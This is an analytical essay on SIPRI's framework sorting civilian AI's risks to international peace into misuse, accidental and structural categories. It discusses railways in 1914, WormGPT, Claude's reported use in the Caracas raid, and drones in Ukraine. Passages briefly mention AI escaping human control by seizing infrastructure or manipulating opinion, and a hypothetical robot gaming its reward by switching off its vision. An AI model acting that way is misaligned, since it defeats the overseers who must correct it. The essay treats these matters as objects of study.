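# Misuse, Accidental and Structural Risks: A Framework for How Civilian AI Could Harm International Peace and Security

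## What the framework classifies and where it comes from

Companies and universities build chatbots, delivery drones and drug-discovery software for civilian purposes, but these products, and the competition to build them, can make political violence and war more likely. Researchers commonly sort these dangers by whether the harm comes from misuse, accidents or structural effects on society. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) applied these categories to civilian AI as a whole in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control, published the report. Vincent Boulanin and Jules Palayer work at SIPRI, and Charles Ovink works at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

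Under the framework, misuse risk is the possibility that someone deliberately uses a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. For example, in the last days of Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio clip spread online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He lost to a Russia-friendly rival, though people still dispute whether the clip decided the result.

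Accidental risk is the possibility that using an AI system as intended causes unintended harm. For example, chatbots make factual errors that accumulate on the internet, making it harder for citizens to tell what is true. If a cyberattack then paralyses part of the economy, a government may struggle to calm a public that already blames a foreign state.

Structural risk covers the ways AI development and deployment can have "unintended negative consequences on society at large". For example, automation could put many people out of work within a few years, and the unemployment could lead to unrest and the rise of more antagonistic political forces. This could happen without anyone using AI to attack others or any system malfunctioning.

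The last definition is the loosest, because an accident is also an unintended negative consequence. Structural risks must therefore differ from accidents in the scale of their effects and in their source, which is the progress of AI in general rather than the use of one system.

### The basic terms

Civilian AI is AI that people research, develop or deploy for non-military purposes. The classification depends on the original purpose, so a farmer's drone is still civilian AI after a soldier has attached a grenade to it. Some civilian AI is specialised, such as a program that predicts whether a drug will be toxic. General-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots and AI agents, can perform many kinds of task.

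International peace and security means the absence of armed conflict between and within states, together with the political conditions that prevent it. Diplomats often use the phrase this broadly. When Khalilur Rahman, the president of the UN General Assembly, closed its general debate in September 2026, he said that maintaining peace and security "meant more than containing violence", according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), and mentioned prevention, mediation and investment in the conditions that sustain peace. The Slovak clip injured no one, so it counts only because the definition includes political conditions. But under a definition this broad, almost any social ill can qualify if someone links it to a war through enough intermediate steps.

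Specialists in arms control and export control use "dual-use" for technology with both civilian and military uses. People who write about the effects of technology on society often use the term more broadly, for technology with a good (or at least harmless) intended purpose and a possible harmful use that its developers did not intend. A commercial drone is dual-use in both senses. Voice-imitation software that a political operative uses to fake a candidate's speech is dual-use only in the broad sense, because that use is not military. Boulanin and colleagues trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, where it referred to technologies behind weapons of mass destruction that also had peaceful purposes. They note that the broad sense includes malicious cyber activity and political influence operations, and most of their examples of misuse are dual-use only in that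 sense.

### The gap between civilian and military talks

For about a decade, diplomats discussing AI and war focused mostly on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. These discussions took place mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Since 2023, diplomats have also discussed AI for targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, as SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* recounts. A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) gave them another venue. All of these discussions concerned AI that armed forces would acquire and use for military purposes.

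States negotiated on civilian AI separately from military matters. In September 2024, UN member states adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, a set of shared commitments on digital technology, and confined its aims to "the non-military domain". Boulanin and colleagues write that this limit largely excluded the question of how people could turn civilian AI into a weapon.

Ovink described the problem with this division in an earlier essay for ORF, an Indian think tank. His example was a group of researchers with a machine-learning model that predicted toxicity to help drug developers avoid dangerous compounds. They adapted it to look for toxic molecules instead, and it suggested 40,000 in six hours. The researchers disclosed the experiment in 2022 as a warning. If a delegation raised it in a forum on civilian technology, other states could object that chemical weapons are a military subject,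 and in a forum on autonomous weapons they could object that a drug-discovery program is not a weapon.

The gap was never total, since states that belong to the chemical and biological weapons conventions have begun expert discussions on AI, some of them with industry. Those conventions would be a natural place to address the toxic molecules. No comparable treaty body exists for a fake election clip or for mass unemployment. SIPRI also found the same division inside governments. Economy or industry ministries usually handle responsible AI development, while cybersecurity authorities, interior ministries and defence ministries each handle part of the misuse problem. In SIPRI's account, the breakthrough in generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, made the omission hard to ignore more than anything else did. It showed a wide public how a consumer product might help with propaganda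 or hacking.

UN bodies have given AI far more attention since then, but their approach has mostly stayed the same. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), a resolution from its First Committee, which handles disarmament. In August 2025 it created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to the non-military domain. Its list of topics for the Dialogue includes safe and trustworthy systems, human rights and open-source software, but not peace and conflict. The panel has a slightly broader remit, which is to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and Boulanin and colleagues hope it will draw attention to dangers from new developments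 such as AI agents.

AI had become a central subject of UN debate by September 2026. By Rahman's count, 128 delegations raised it in that year's general debate, up from five in 2022. But in November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, split over a Russian draft resolution on AI governance, approving it by 79 votes to 57 over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42. The draft covers only non-military uses, and the full Assembly is due to consider it in December. Civilian AI governance has therefore become contentious in its own right, and states that cannot agree on it seem unlikely to widen the agenda to weapons.

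### The project behind the report

The European Union funded the three-year project that produced the SIPRI report. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) was the legal basis. It set aside about €1.78 million and put UNODA in charge, with SIPRI in support. UNODA announced the launch in April 2023 in *ODA and SIPRI launch initiative on responsible innovation in AI* (2023), although the SIPRI report dates the activities from 2022.

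Between then and 2025 the authors organised seven dialogues with people from different sectors, two public panels, six closed-door roundtables with companies, five workshops for graduate students and four roundtables with university faculty. SIPRI held the first dialogue online with UNODA in September 2023, when fifteen experts spent two days mapping how people might misuse peaceful research. The 2024 student workshops in Tallinn and Lisbon had 18 participants each, who practised attacking and defending in invented scenarios, according to UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025). More than 200 experts contributed over the whole project. The consultation was broad, but the organisers chose whom to invite, and the report states the authors' own views, not those of SIPRI, the UN or the EU.

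The framework is broader than the project's mandate. The Council's decision refers to "diversion and misuse" of civilian AI by "irresponsible actors", which is only misuse risk. The overview of UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*, a teaching resource that the project issued in July 2025, uses the same wording. Four months later, the report covered misuse but added separate headings for accidents and structural effects, which often involve no bad actor.

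The Council also specified that the project should not establish new standards, principles or regulation. This may help explain why the authors put so much emphasis on responsible innovation, which means identifying, evaluating and reducing possible harms while still doing the research or building the product. They call for government intervention as well as voluntary practice.

### The causal pathway is one dimension of four

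Boulanin and colleagues list four dimensions for describing a risk. The first is the causal pathway, or how AI comes to do harm, and the categories of misuse, accident and structure cover only this dimension. The second is the characteristics of the AI, above all whether it is general-purpose or specialised, which affects how much data and computing power someone would need to repurpose it. The third is the domain of impact, which can be political (elections, for example), cyber (networks and the information on them) or physical (human life and infrastructure). The fourth is the state of knowledge, or whether the risk is known or speculative.

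The authors illustrate the scheme with a diagram of eight examples. Three of them, placed according to the descriptions in the report's text, come out like this:

| Example | Causal pathway | Characteristics of the AI | Domain of impact | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponised delivery drones | Misuse | Specialised | Physical | Known |
| Superintelligent AI escaping human control | Accidental | General-purpose | Physical, possibly political | Speculative |
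| Job displacement leading to social unrest | Structural | General-purpose | Political | Speculative |

The drone example is the easiest to classify, because armed forces already use commercial drones in war on a large scale. The other two are harder. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them, could be a physical risk if an AI system seized critical infrastructure, or a political one if it manipulated public opinion. Job displacement is hard to place in the last column, which separates known risks from speculative ones. The authors say automation is already under way, so the first link in the chain is known, but the later links, from unemployment to unrest to conflict, are conjecture. The last column is also the most likely to go out of date, because a speculative risk becomes known when it happens, while its causal pathway stays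 the same.

A risk's pathway tends to correlate with how well the risk is known. Misuse is mostly known, while the experts the authors consulted disagreed far more about accidents and structural effects. One exception is chatbot errors, which are an accidental risk under these definitions but already circulate on the internet.

The 2025 report separates how harm arises from which domain it affects. It organises its survey of risks by causal pathway, which it describes as a useful way to see the link between a piece of civilian technology and international peace and security. The two dimensions are easy to confuse. According to UNODA, Boulanin himself listed three kinds of risk at a UN side event in October 2024: accidental risks from design failures, political risks from misuse, and physical risks, including those from AI in military robots. The first kind is defined by its cause and the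 other two by their domain, so the Slovak clip and the weaponised drone fall under different headings even though both are misuse.

### Where the three categories come from

The categories are older than the SIPRI report. Much of the earlier literature on AI risk divided risks into misuse and accidents. For misuse, Boulanin and colleagues cite *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Miles Brundage and his co-authors published in February 2018. For the idea that complex technology has unintended effects even when used as intended, they cite *Normal Accidents*, sociologist Charles Perrow's book about high-risk technologies in general. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe added the structural category in February 2019, in a short essay for the website Lawfare, arguing that misuse and accidents capture only the end of the causal chain. In 2025 the SIPRI report adopted all three categories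 and applied them to AI of civilian origin and to harms that affect peace and security.

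## The argument for adding a structural category

Before 2019, computer scientists who wrote about the dangers of AI mostly had accidents in mind, and security researchers mostly had misuse in mind.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poorly designed AI systems. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or switch off its vision because its designers reward it for seeing no mess. It might throw away someone's phone because nobody has time to check every item. While still learning, it might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, and habits that were safe in an office might be dangerous in a factory. In every case the fault lies with the design or the training. The paper expresses support for work on security, economics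 and policy but does not attempt any.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covers only scenarios in which a person or organisation uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. Its note on scope excludes indirect threats, such as mass unemployment, and threats from the interaction of people who mean no harm, such as a race between competing groups that skimp on safety, though it calls these threats "real, important, and urgent". A year later, Allan Dafoe, one of the paper's 26 authors, and Remco Zwetsloot, a doctoral student in political science at Yale, wrote an essay that named the excluded threats structural risks.

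### The premises

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, thought the division into misuse and accidents was useful but incomplete. Their first premise is that both categories tend to focus attention on the last step before a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Governments then concentrate their policies on that step. They write ethical guidelines for engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish culprits, even when the chain of causes is much longer and offers earlier chances to intervene.

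The next premise is that technology shapes the situation in which people make decisions. It can make defensive preparations look offensive, or make a competition look winner-take-all. It can also let someone gain privately by exposing the public to harm, or get better performance by giving up some safety. A technology that does any of these things can push sensible people into risky choices, even if it works perfectly and is never misused.

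Zwetsloot and Dafoe's last premise is that, in many situations, the risk would stay about the same even if one person behaved better. People who think about misuse imagine changing a malicious person's motives or access, while people who think about accidents imagine a more patient or competent engineer. Both assume that this change would have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that policy needs a third perspective, that social scientists and historians should join the engineers and ethicists, and that some risks call for collective rules because no company or country can remove them alone.

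This perspective concerns both how AI affects structure and how structure affects AI. If AI helps hackers more than it helps defenders, for example, states will feel pressure to break into each other's networks before a crisis starts and to escalate quickly once it does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make a similar argument about nuclear deterrence. In the other direction, competition and career worries can lead engineers to accept dangers they would otherwise avoid, as they did before a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018.

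The premise about the last step is a generalisation, and it fits the work on accidents better than the work on misuse. Brundage and colleagues had already proposed that researchers assess risks before publishing, that licences control access to some systems, and that the field develop a culture of responsibility. These measures take effect long before an attacker acts, so the complaint is somewhat unfair about how early in the chain the earlier work proposed to intervene. It is right about which harms that work covered, because the measures are meant to hinder attackers and would do little about a race between companies or governments that mean no harm.

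### Railways and the war of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways before the First World War to illustrate the premise about situations. Railways could carry huge conscript armies to a frontier, but only on interlocking schedules. A government therefore had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and a neighbour that waited to learn its intentions risked losing the war. On this interpretation, the railways helped cause a war that governments entered largely for defensive reasons, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

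The technology had certainly changed. *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, Derrick's talk for Britain's National Archives, reports that a double-track line could carry 12 trains a day during the Franco-Prussian war of 1870 and 60 on the eve of the First World War. Germany depended on those trains for its plan to defeat France first and then move its forces east to meet Russia. It was also under time pressure. In a letter to the chancellor on 29 July 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that the military situation was becoming less favourable by the day as Germany's neighbours prepared (Moltke, 1914, in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*). The historian A. J. P. Taylor went furthest in blaming the railways, writing that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables".

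Historians have challenged this account on several grounds, including whether the railways left so little choice. When the Kaiser asked at the start of August whether the army could go east instead, Moltke told him that the plan could not be changed, an exchange The Globalist also recounts. General Staab, the head of the army's railway department, learned of this only after the war. According to the military historian Peter Tsouras, Staab was so insulted that he wrote a book in 1925 to show how he could have moved a million men east in ten days. Staab was defending his department's reputation, so his figures deserve some suspicion. But if he was even roughly right, the general staff's failure to prepare another plan constrained the Kaiser more than the railways did.

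There is also doubt about which side the railways helped. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that railways, like machine guns and barbed wire, gave defenders a large and growing advantage, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had it. False beliefs can shape a situation as much as true ones, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe include misunderstanding among the things to look for. But if the problem was a false belief, the remedy would have been better military analysis rather than changes to the railways.

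The most damaging doubt is whether everyone wanted to avoid war. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) disagree about this in *New Light on 1914?*. Marc Trachtenberg finds that German, Russian and French leaders all thought it might be better to fight now than later, which seems to fit a structural explanation. Yet he also doubts that military schedules overwhelmed diplomacy, because the continental governments gave surprisingly little thought to what a settlement might contain. Dale Copeland answers that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, because this was a good and perhaps last chance to fight before Russia grew too strong. He argues that France and Russia mobilised because they saw that war was coming within days anyway. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, portrays the German chancellor as slightly less warlike, a gambler who backed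 a local Balkan war and accepted the risk of a continental one. The National Interest's *The Great War* reports that historians now give more weight to German responsibility than to accident or inflexible timetables.

If Copeland is right, 1914 is a poor example for the claim that changing one actor leaves the risk about as high, because a German government with different preferences would probably have prevented the war that summer. It is still a decent example of technology shaping a situation, since Russia's rearmament, including new strategic railways, was part of what frightened the Germans. In *The Great Train Race*, Mitchell (1992) makes the more modest claim that railways did not lead directly to war but made international competition faster. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who call railways a contributing factor and acknowledge the debate, need no more than that for their premise about situations,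 but their claim about single actors needs other support.

### How much one actor matters

"Misuse, Accidental and Structural Risks" supports adding a structural category with a comparison to an avalanche, after which it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than which skier set it off. Whether the comparison holds depends on how many skiers there are and how careless each one is, so it helps to try some invented numbers.

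If ten actors each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 40%. Making one actor perfectly safe lowers that total only to about 37%, whereas halving every actor's risk to 2.5% lowers it to about 22%.

This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of structural measures, because halving ten actors' risks is a much bigger change than eliminating one actor's. Making five of the ten perfectly safe would lower the total to about 23%, nearly the same. The arithmetic shows only that a large reduction requires changing the behaviour of many actors. The case for structural measures has to be that one regulation, treaty or shift in incentives is easier to achieve than persuading five actors separately. That is often plausible, but it needs evidence in each case.

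The result also depends on the risk being spread evenly over a fairly large group. In the table, the total risk stays at about 40% and only its distribution changes.

| Who carries the risk | Total risk | Total after making one actor perfectly safe |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred actors at 0.5% each | 39% | 39% |
| Ten actors at 5% each | 40% | 37% |
| Two actors at 22.5% each | 40% | 22.5% |
| One reckless actor at 37%, nine others at 0.5% each | 40% | 4%, if the reckless one becomes safe |

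One actor matters a great deal when there are few actors or when that one is far more dangerous than the rest. This is true in some parts of civilian AI but not in others. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable general-purpose models, so a change at any one of them could make a real difference. But once a company has released a model for anyone to download, a change in one user's behavior makes almost no difference.

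The calculation also assumes that the actors don't react to each other. If the newly safe actor found a method that halves the other nine's risk when they copy it, the total falls to about 20%. If it became safe by leaving the market and an equally careless newcomer takes its place, the total returns to 40%. Competition makes the second outcome more likely, which is probably the best reason to believe Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim about single actors. Finally, the calculation assumes that any one actor can cause the disaster alone. If the disaster happens only when every actor fails, one careful actor is enough to prevent it.

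### Structure and agency

Zwetsloot and Dafoe call their perspective structural because social scientists contrast structure with agency, meaning the choices of particular people, companies or states. They cite no particular theory, but scholars of international relations have debated this contrast for decades, and the work of two of them helps show what the argument requires.

Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), explained recurring rivalry between states by the absence of a government above them and the distribution of power among them. A state that only wants to be safe still arms itself, because nobody else is sure to protect it, and replacing its leader with a gentler one does not remove the pressure to arm. This is the purest form of the claim about single actors. It also fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remark that structural problems are harder to solve between countries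 than within them, where legislatures and courts can bind everyone at once. But Waltz meant something much narrower by structure than they do. He treated even nuclear weapons as a property of the states that own them, and he would not have counted a railway timetable as structure. For a strict follower of Waltz, AI would change the structure of world politics only by making some states much stronger relative to others.

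In articles published in 1987 and 1992, Alexander Wendt objected that states help make the structure that constrains them. A history of treating each other as enemies can turn two countries into enemies, whereas the absence of a world government does not. The United States worries more about a few North Korean nuclear weapons than about hundreds of British ones, although the British ones could do more damage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument also relies partly on Wendt's view. If structure were as hard to change as Waltz thought, they would have little reason to recommend new norms and institutions, or to take hope from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

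Robert Jervis, who introduced the exchange about 1914, makes the connection with a story from teaching. On the first day of a world politics course, he explains the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both refuse than if they both cooperate. Occasionally a student asks, "Who put the people in this situation?" The question is worth asking about AI too. Somebody laid the railway lines and wrote the mobilisation plans, and somebody decides today how quickly to release a new model. Finding a structural cause therefore does not clear everyone of responsibility, because the structure people face is often the result of choices other people made earlier.

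### A class of risks or a way of looking at any risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe refer to a structural "perspective" through most of their essay. But they introduce it by pointing to "other kinds of risk" that do not fit under misuse or accident, and they end by discussing structural risks in the plural. Some later writers treat structure as a perspective on risk, and others treat it as a separate category of risk.

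Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that structure is primarily a perspective. They had found themselves confused about where the category ended. Suppose researchers release a language model because their careers depend on publishing, and propagandists then use it to mass-produce misinformation. This is misuse, because the propagandists mean harm, but it also has a structural cause in the researchers' incentives. Using only one label would leave out part of the explanation. Treating structure as a perspective avoids this problem, because people can look for structural causes in any risk, however they classify it.

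It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, or how much to spend on structural risk versus misuse. A government can still ask how much people's incentives contribute to a particular risk, and whether changing those incentives would reduce it more than another measure would.

Clarke and Whittlestone keep two loose groups, which correspond to the two questions in the original essay. One contains AI risks with structural causes, like the published language model. The other contains dangers that AI worsens but that are not really about AI, such as monopolies that grow because AI makes big companies easier to run. Both groups overlap with misuse and accidents. In a later comment, Clarke doubted whether even these groups were worth having, because things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and it is unclear what it means to say that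 a harm is "mostly" due to one of them.

Calling a harm "structural" may also make it seem that nobody is to blame. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online essay from 2023, the AI researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounds much more as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A company might therefore prefer that label.

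However, people who divide up work need categories, and structural risk can be defined fairly clearly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends, with causes that build up slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to counteract them. This definition separates them from misuse. The paper then puts the whole category out of scope because such problems are unlikely to have a single technical solution. That is reasonable for a technical paper, but it also shows how easily people can treat a separate category as someone else's job, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to ask how competition affects developers' own work on safety.

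Treating structural risk as a separate category can also make it seem more distant than it is. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) describes the structural risks of AI agents as mostly theoretical and not yet materialised. That may be true of the large-scale harms the paper refers to, which could come from using agents as imperfect substitutes for human workers. But the incentives that lead companies to release agents early are also structural, and they already exist.

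*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) has both a class of "systemic" risks, which emerge as AI becomes part of larger social, economic and political systems, and a separate list of "risk amplifiers", which make every category of risk more likely and more severe. Competitive pressure fits naturally among the amplifiers, where it can apply to both misuse and accidents.

SIPRI treats structural risks as a class rather than a perspective, and its report lists four scenarios. In one, more capable AI redistributes power within and between states. In another, people depend on AI so heavily that they lose skills and judgement. The third concerns the minerals, energy, water and cheap labour that AI development consumes, and the fourth concerns whether developers should make their most advanced models openly available. Diplomats can more easily ask for a discussion of water shortages or open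 models than of a perspective. The list can also accommodate concerns that experts on the Global South often put first, including the poor pay of workers who label data for AI companies.

The drawback is that the boundaries blur on both sides. In 2019 an accident meant an AI system behaving in an unintended way, so harm from a technology that worked as intended counted as neither accident nor misuse. SIPRI's accidental risk already includes such harm. Its example is the internal combustion engine, which worked so well that it was widely adopted, and its emissions warmed the climate. But Clarke and Whittlestone use fossil fuels' effect on the climate to illustrate what accidents and misuse leave out. The railways of 1914 could also count as an accidental risk under SIPRI's definitions.

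On the other side, the structural scenarios often overlap with misuse. SIPRI worries that hostile states could exploit people's dependence on AI, that attackers could insert malicious data into models through the supply chain, and that openly available models could help people turn commercial drones into weapons. Each of these requires someone who intends harm. The overlap isn't a problem if structural risk is a perspective, but anyone who treats it as a separate class has to explain why these cases are not simply misuse.

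SIPRI's four scenarios also deal mainly with how AI affects structure, and none is about competition making developers careless with their own systems. The report returns to that concern in its conclusions, where it describes AI risk management as a collective action problem. Everyone would benefit if all developers took precautions, but each is tempted to leave them to others. SIPRI therefore wants governments to set minimum standards for the whole AI community.

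## Misuse risk: whose intentions count

Researchers agree that misuse is deliberate, but they disagree about who decides whether a deliberate use is wrong. SIPRI defines misuse as use that the technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define it as using AI "in an unethical manner", most clearly when the motive is malicious. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* requires both that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm and that this goes against the developer's wishes. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse without reference to the developer, as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes".

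The choice of definition usually makes no difference. A fraudster who imitates a woman's voice to empty her bank account commits misuse under all four. But a harmless and ethical act could count as misuse only under SIPRI's definition. If a journalist used a company's chatbot to investigate the company, its managers might well find this undesirable, though presumably nobody at SIPRI would call it misuse.

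Google DeepMind's emphasis on the developer makes sense because its paper aims to group risks by the precautions that work against them. If a user is hostile, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious activity, limit access to vetted customers and stop thieves from copying the model. None of this helps if the developer has bad intentions.

Anderljung and Hazell avoid that problem but have to decide what counts as harm. They admit this depends on people's values, call misuse a "contentious and political concept", and try to stick to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. This approach works for fraud but less well for war, where each side usually thinks the other is doing the harm.

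### Tools built to do harm

In 2023 a seller on hacker forums advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails and malicious code. Its creator wanted customers to commit crimes with it, so a fraudster who does so is not misusing it under SIPRI's and Google DeepMind's definitions, though he is under the other two.

This leaves a gap in SIPRI's framework. WormGPT is civilian AI, since its purpose is criminal rather than military. But the damage its customers do is not misuse in SIPRI's sense or an accident, and a single fraud is not a structural effect on society.

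SIPRI could partly close this gap by also counting the intentions of whoever developed the underlying model. The seller reportedly built WormGPT on GPT-J, a model that the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to download. EleutherAI did not intend GPT-J to be used for fraud, so WormGPT's customers are misusing GPT-J even if they are not misusing WormGPT. This reasoning holds as long as criminals adapt other people's models, which most probably will because training a capable model from scratch is expensive.

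If misuse depends only on the creator's intentions, it excludes some of the worst uses of AI, because governments can commission tools for those purposes. A company that builds a surveillance system for the police presumably wants the police to use it for surveillance. Yet Anderljung and Hazell count the Chinese authorities' use of AI against the Uyghur population of Xinjiang as misuse, and they cite a UN report that the persecution might amount to crimes against humanity.

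### Claude and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The military had access to the model through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir, according to *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) by Reuters, though Reuters could not immediately verify the story. The mission reportedly used AI-enabled targeting to bomb several sites in Caracas. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) contrasts the reported use of Claude with Anthropic's usage guidelines, which prohibit using it to facilitate violence.

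That contrast relies on the wrong rules, so it doesn't show that the raid was a clear case of misuse. The Pentagon's suppliers had agreed to a separate policy with fewer restrictions, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. By January 2026, the policy allowed customers to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Using software to help choose targets is neither, as long as people still decide what to strike.

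Anthropic's view of the raid is harder to establish. *The Cost of Conscience* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that the company contacted Palantir to raise concerns. A Pentagon official later complained in court papers that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, which may have been the raid. The judge, Rita Lin, found nothing in the Pentagon's records showing whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's competence. But neither side disputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

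If the reports are right, a state used a model that began as a commercial product in an attack on another state's capital. Such an attack clearly concerns international peace and security, but it was not misuse under SIPRI's or Google DeepMind's definition, because the developer did not object. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, whether it was misuse depends on whether the attack was ethical, and under Anderljung and Hazell's, on whether its outcome was harmful. Governments would disagree about both.

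In autumn 2025, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It did not object to military work in general. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, stressed that national security agencies already used Claude extensively, for example to analyse intelligence.

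Anthropic had somewhat different reasons for the two bans. It thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and deaths caused by a weapon's software error are closer to an accident than to misuse. It also feared that Claude might collect more surveillance data than its user intended, but its main worry about surveillance was that the technology would work. Amodei argued that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to address.

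Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic in February that its concerns were understandable but other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. A few days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under laws meant to keep saboteurs out of government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its opinions.

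In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

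However the case ends, it shows that a creator's intentions can achieve little by themselves. Lin found that the military usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, or alter or switch off a model the Pentagon had already installed. When the company tried to keep its own definition of misuse, the government treated that as a danger to national security.

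### Drones in Ukraine

SIPRI's example from the physical domain is the commercial drone. Drones for farming and photography increasingly have AI features that let them navigate on their own and follow people or objects, and soldiers want the same features. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the market, has said it unequivocally opposes turning its products into weapons. Armed forces have still used its drones on a massive scale, above all in Ukraine.

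Under SIPRI's definition, this is misuse whichever side does it. Both sides in the war fly DJI drones, but Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, as the UN Charter allows. A Ukrainian officer who attaches a grenade to a drone to stop an advancing column is unlikely to accept that he is misusing it, and most diplomats from countries not allied with Russia would probably agree. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition can distinguish between the two armies, because aggression is unethical in a way that self-defence is not. Anderljung and Hazell's definition can do so only if harm means harm on balance, since a drone that kills an invading soldier has still killed someone.

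DJI's wishes are also hard to know. The title of its November 2022 statement also denied that DJI was a "Chinese military company", a label the US Defense Department had recently given it. The company may sincerely dislike seeing its camera drones used to drop bombs, but it also had a strong commercial reason to say so.

| Case | SIPRI | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Google DeepMind | Anderljung and Hazell |
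|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a chatbot built for fraud | Only as misuse of the underlying model | Yes | Only as misuse of the underlying model | Yes |
| Claude in the Caracas raid | No, because Anthropic did not object | Depends on the ethics of the raid | No, because Anthropic did not object | Depends on whether the outcome was harmful |
| Ukraine's armed DJI drones | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if killing invading soldiers counts as harm | Depends on how one counts harm |

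For protecting peace, Anderljung and Hazell's definition seems the best starting point. It covers criminal toolmakers and abusive governments, and it does not make a company's terms of service the test of whether an act of war is acceptable. Diplomats would still need a standard for harm that neither companies nor individual states control. International law provides one for armed attacks but is much vaguer about election interference. SIPRI's definition is still useful for the narrower purpose of telling a company what to look out for in its own products.

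### A false recording and an extortion campaign

SIPRI's other two examples are easier to classify, and the difficulty with them is to know how much harm they did.

The Slovak recording of 2023 appeared during the "silent period" just before the vote, when parties are supposed to stop discussing the election in the media. The pro-European candidate, Michal Šimečka, quickly denied that it was real, but it still spread widely. His party, Progressive Slovakia, won about 18% of the vote, and Robert Fico's Smer about 23%. The clip alone could explain who came first only if it made roughly one voter in forty switch from Šimečka's party to Fico's, which is possible in principle but would be a large effect for one recording in two days.

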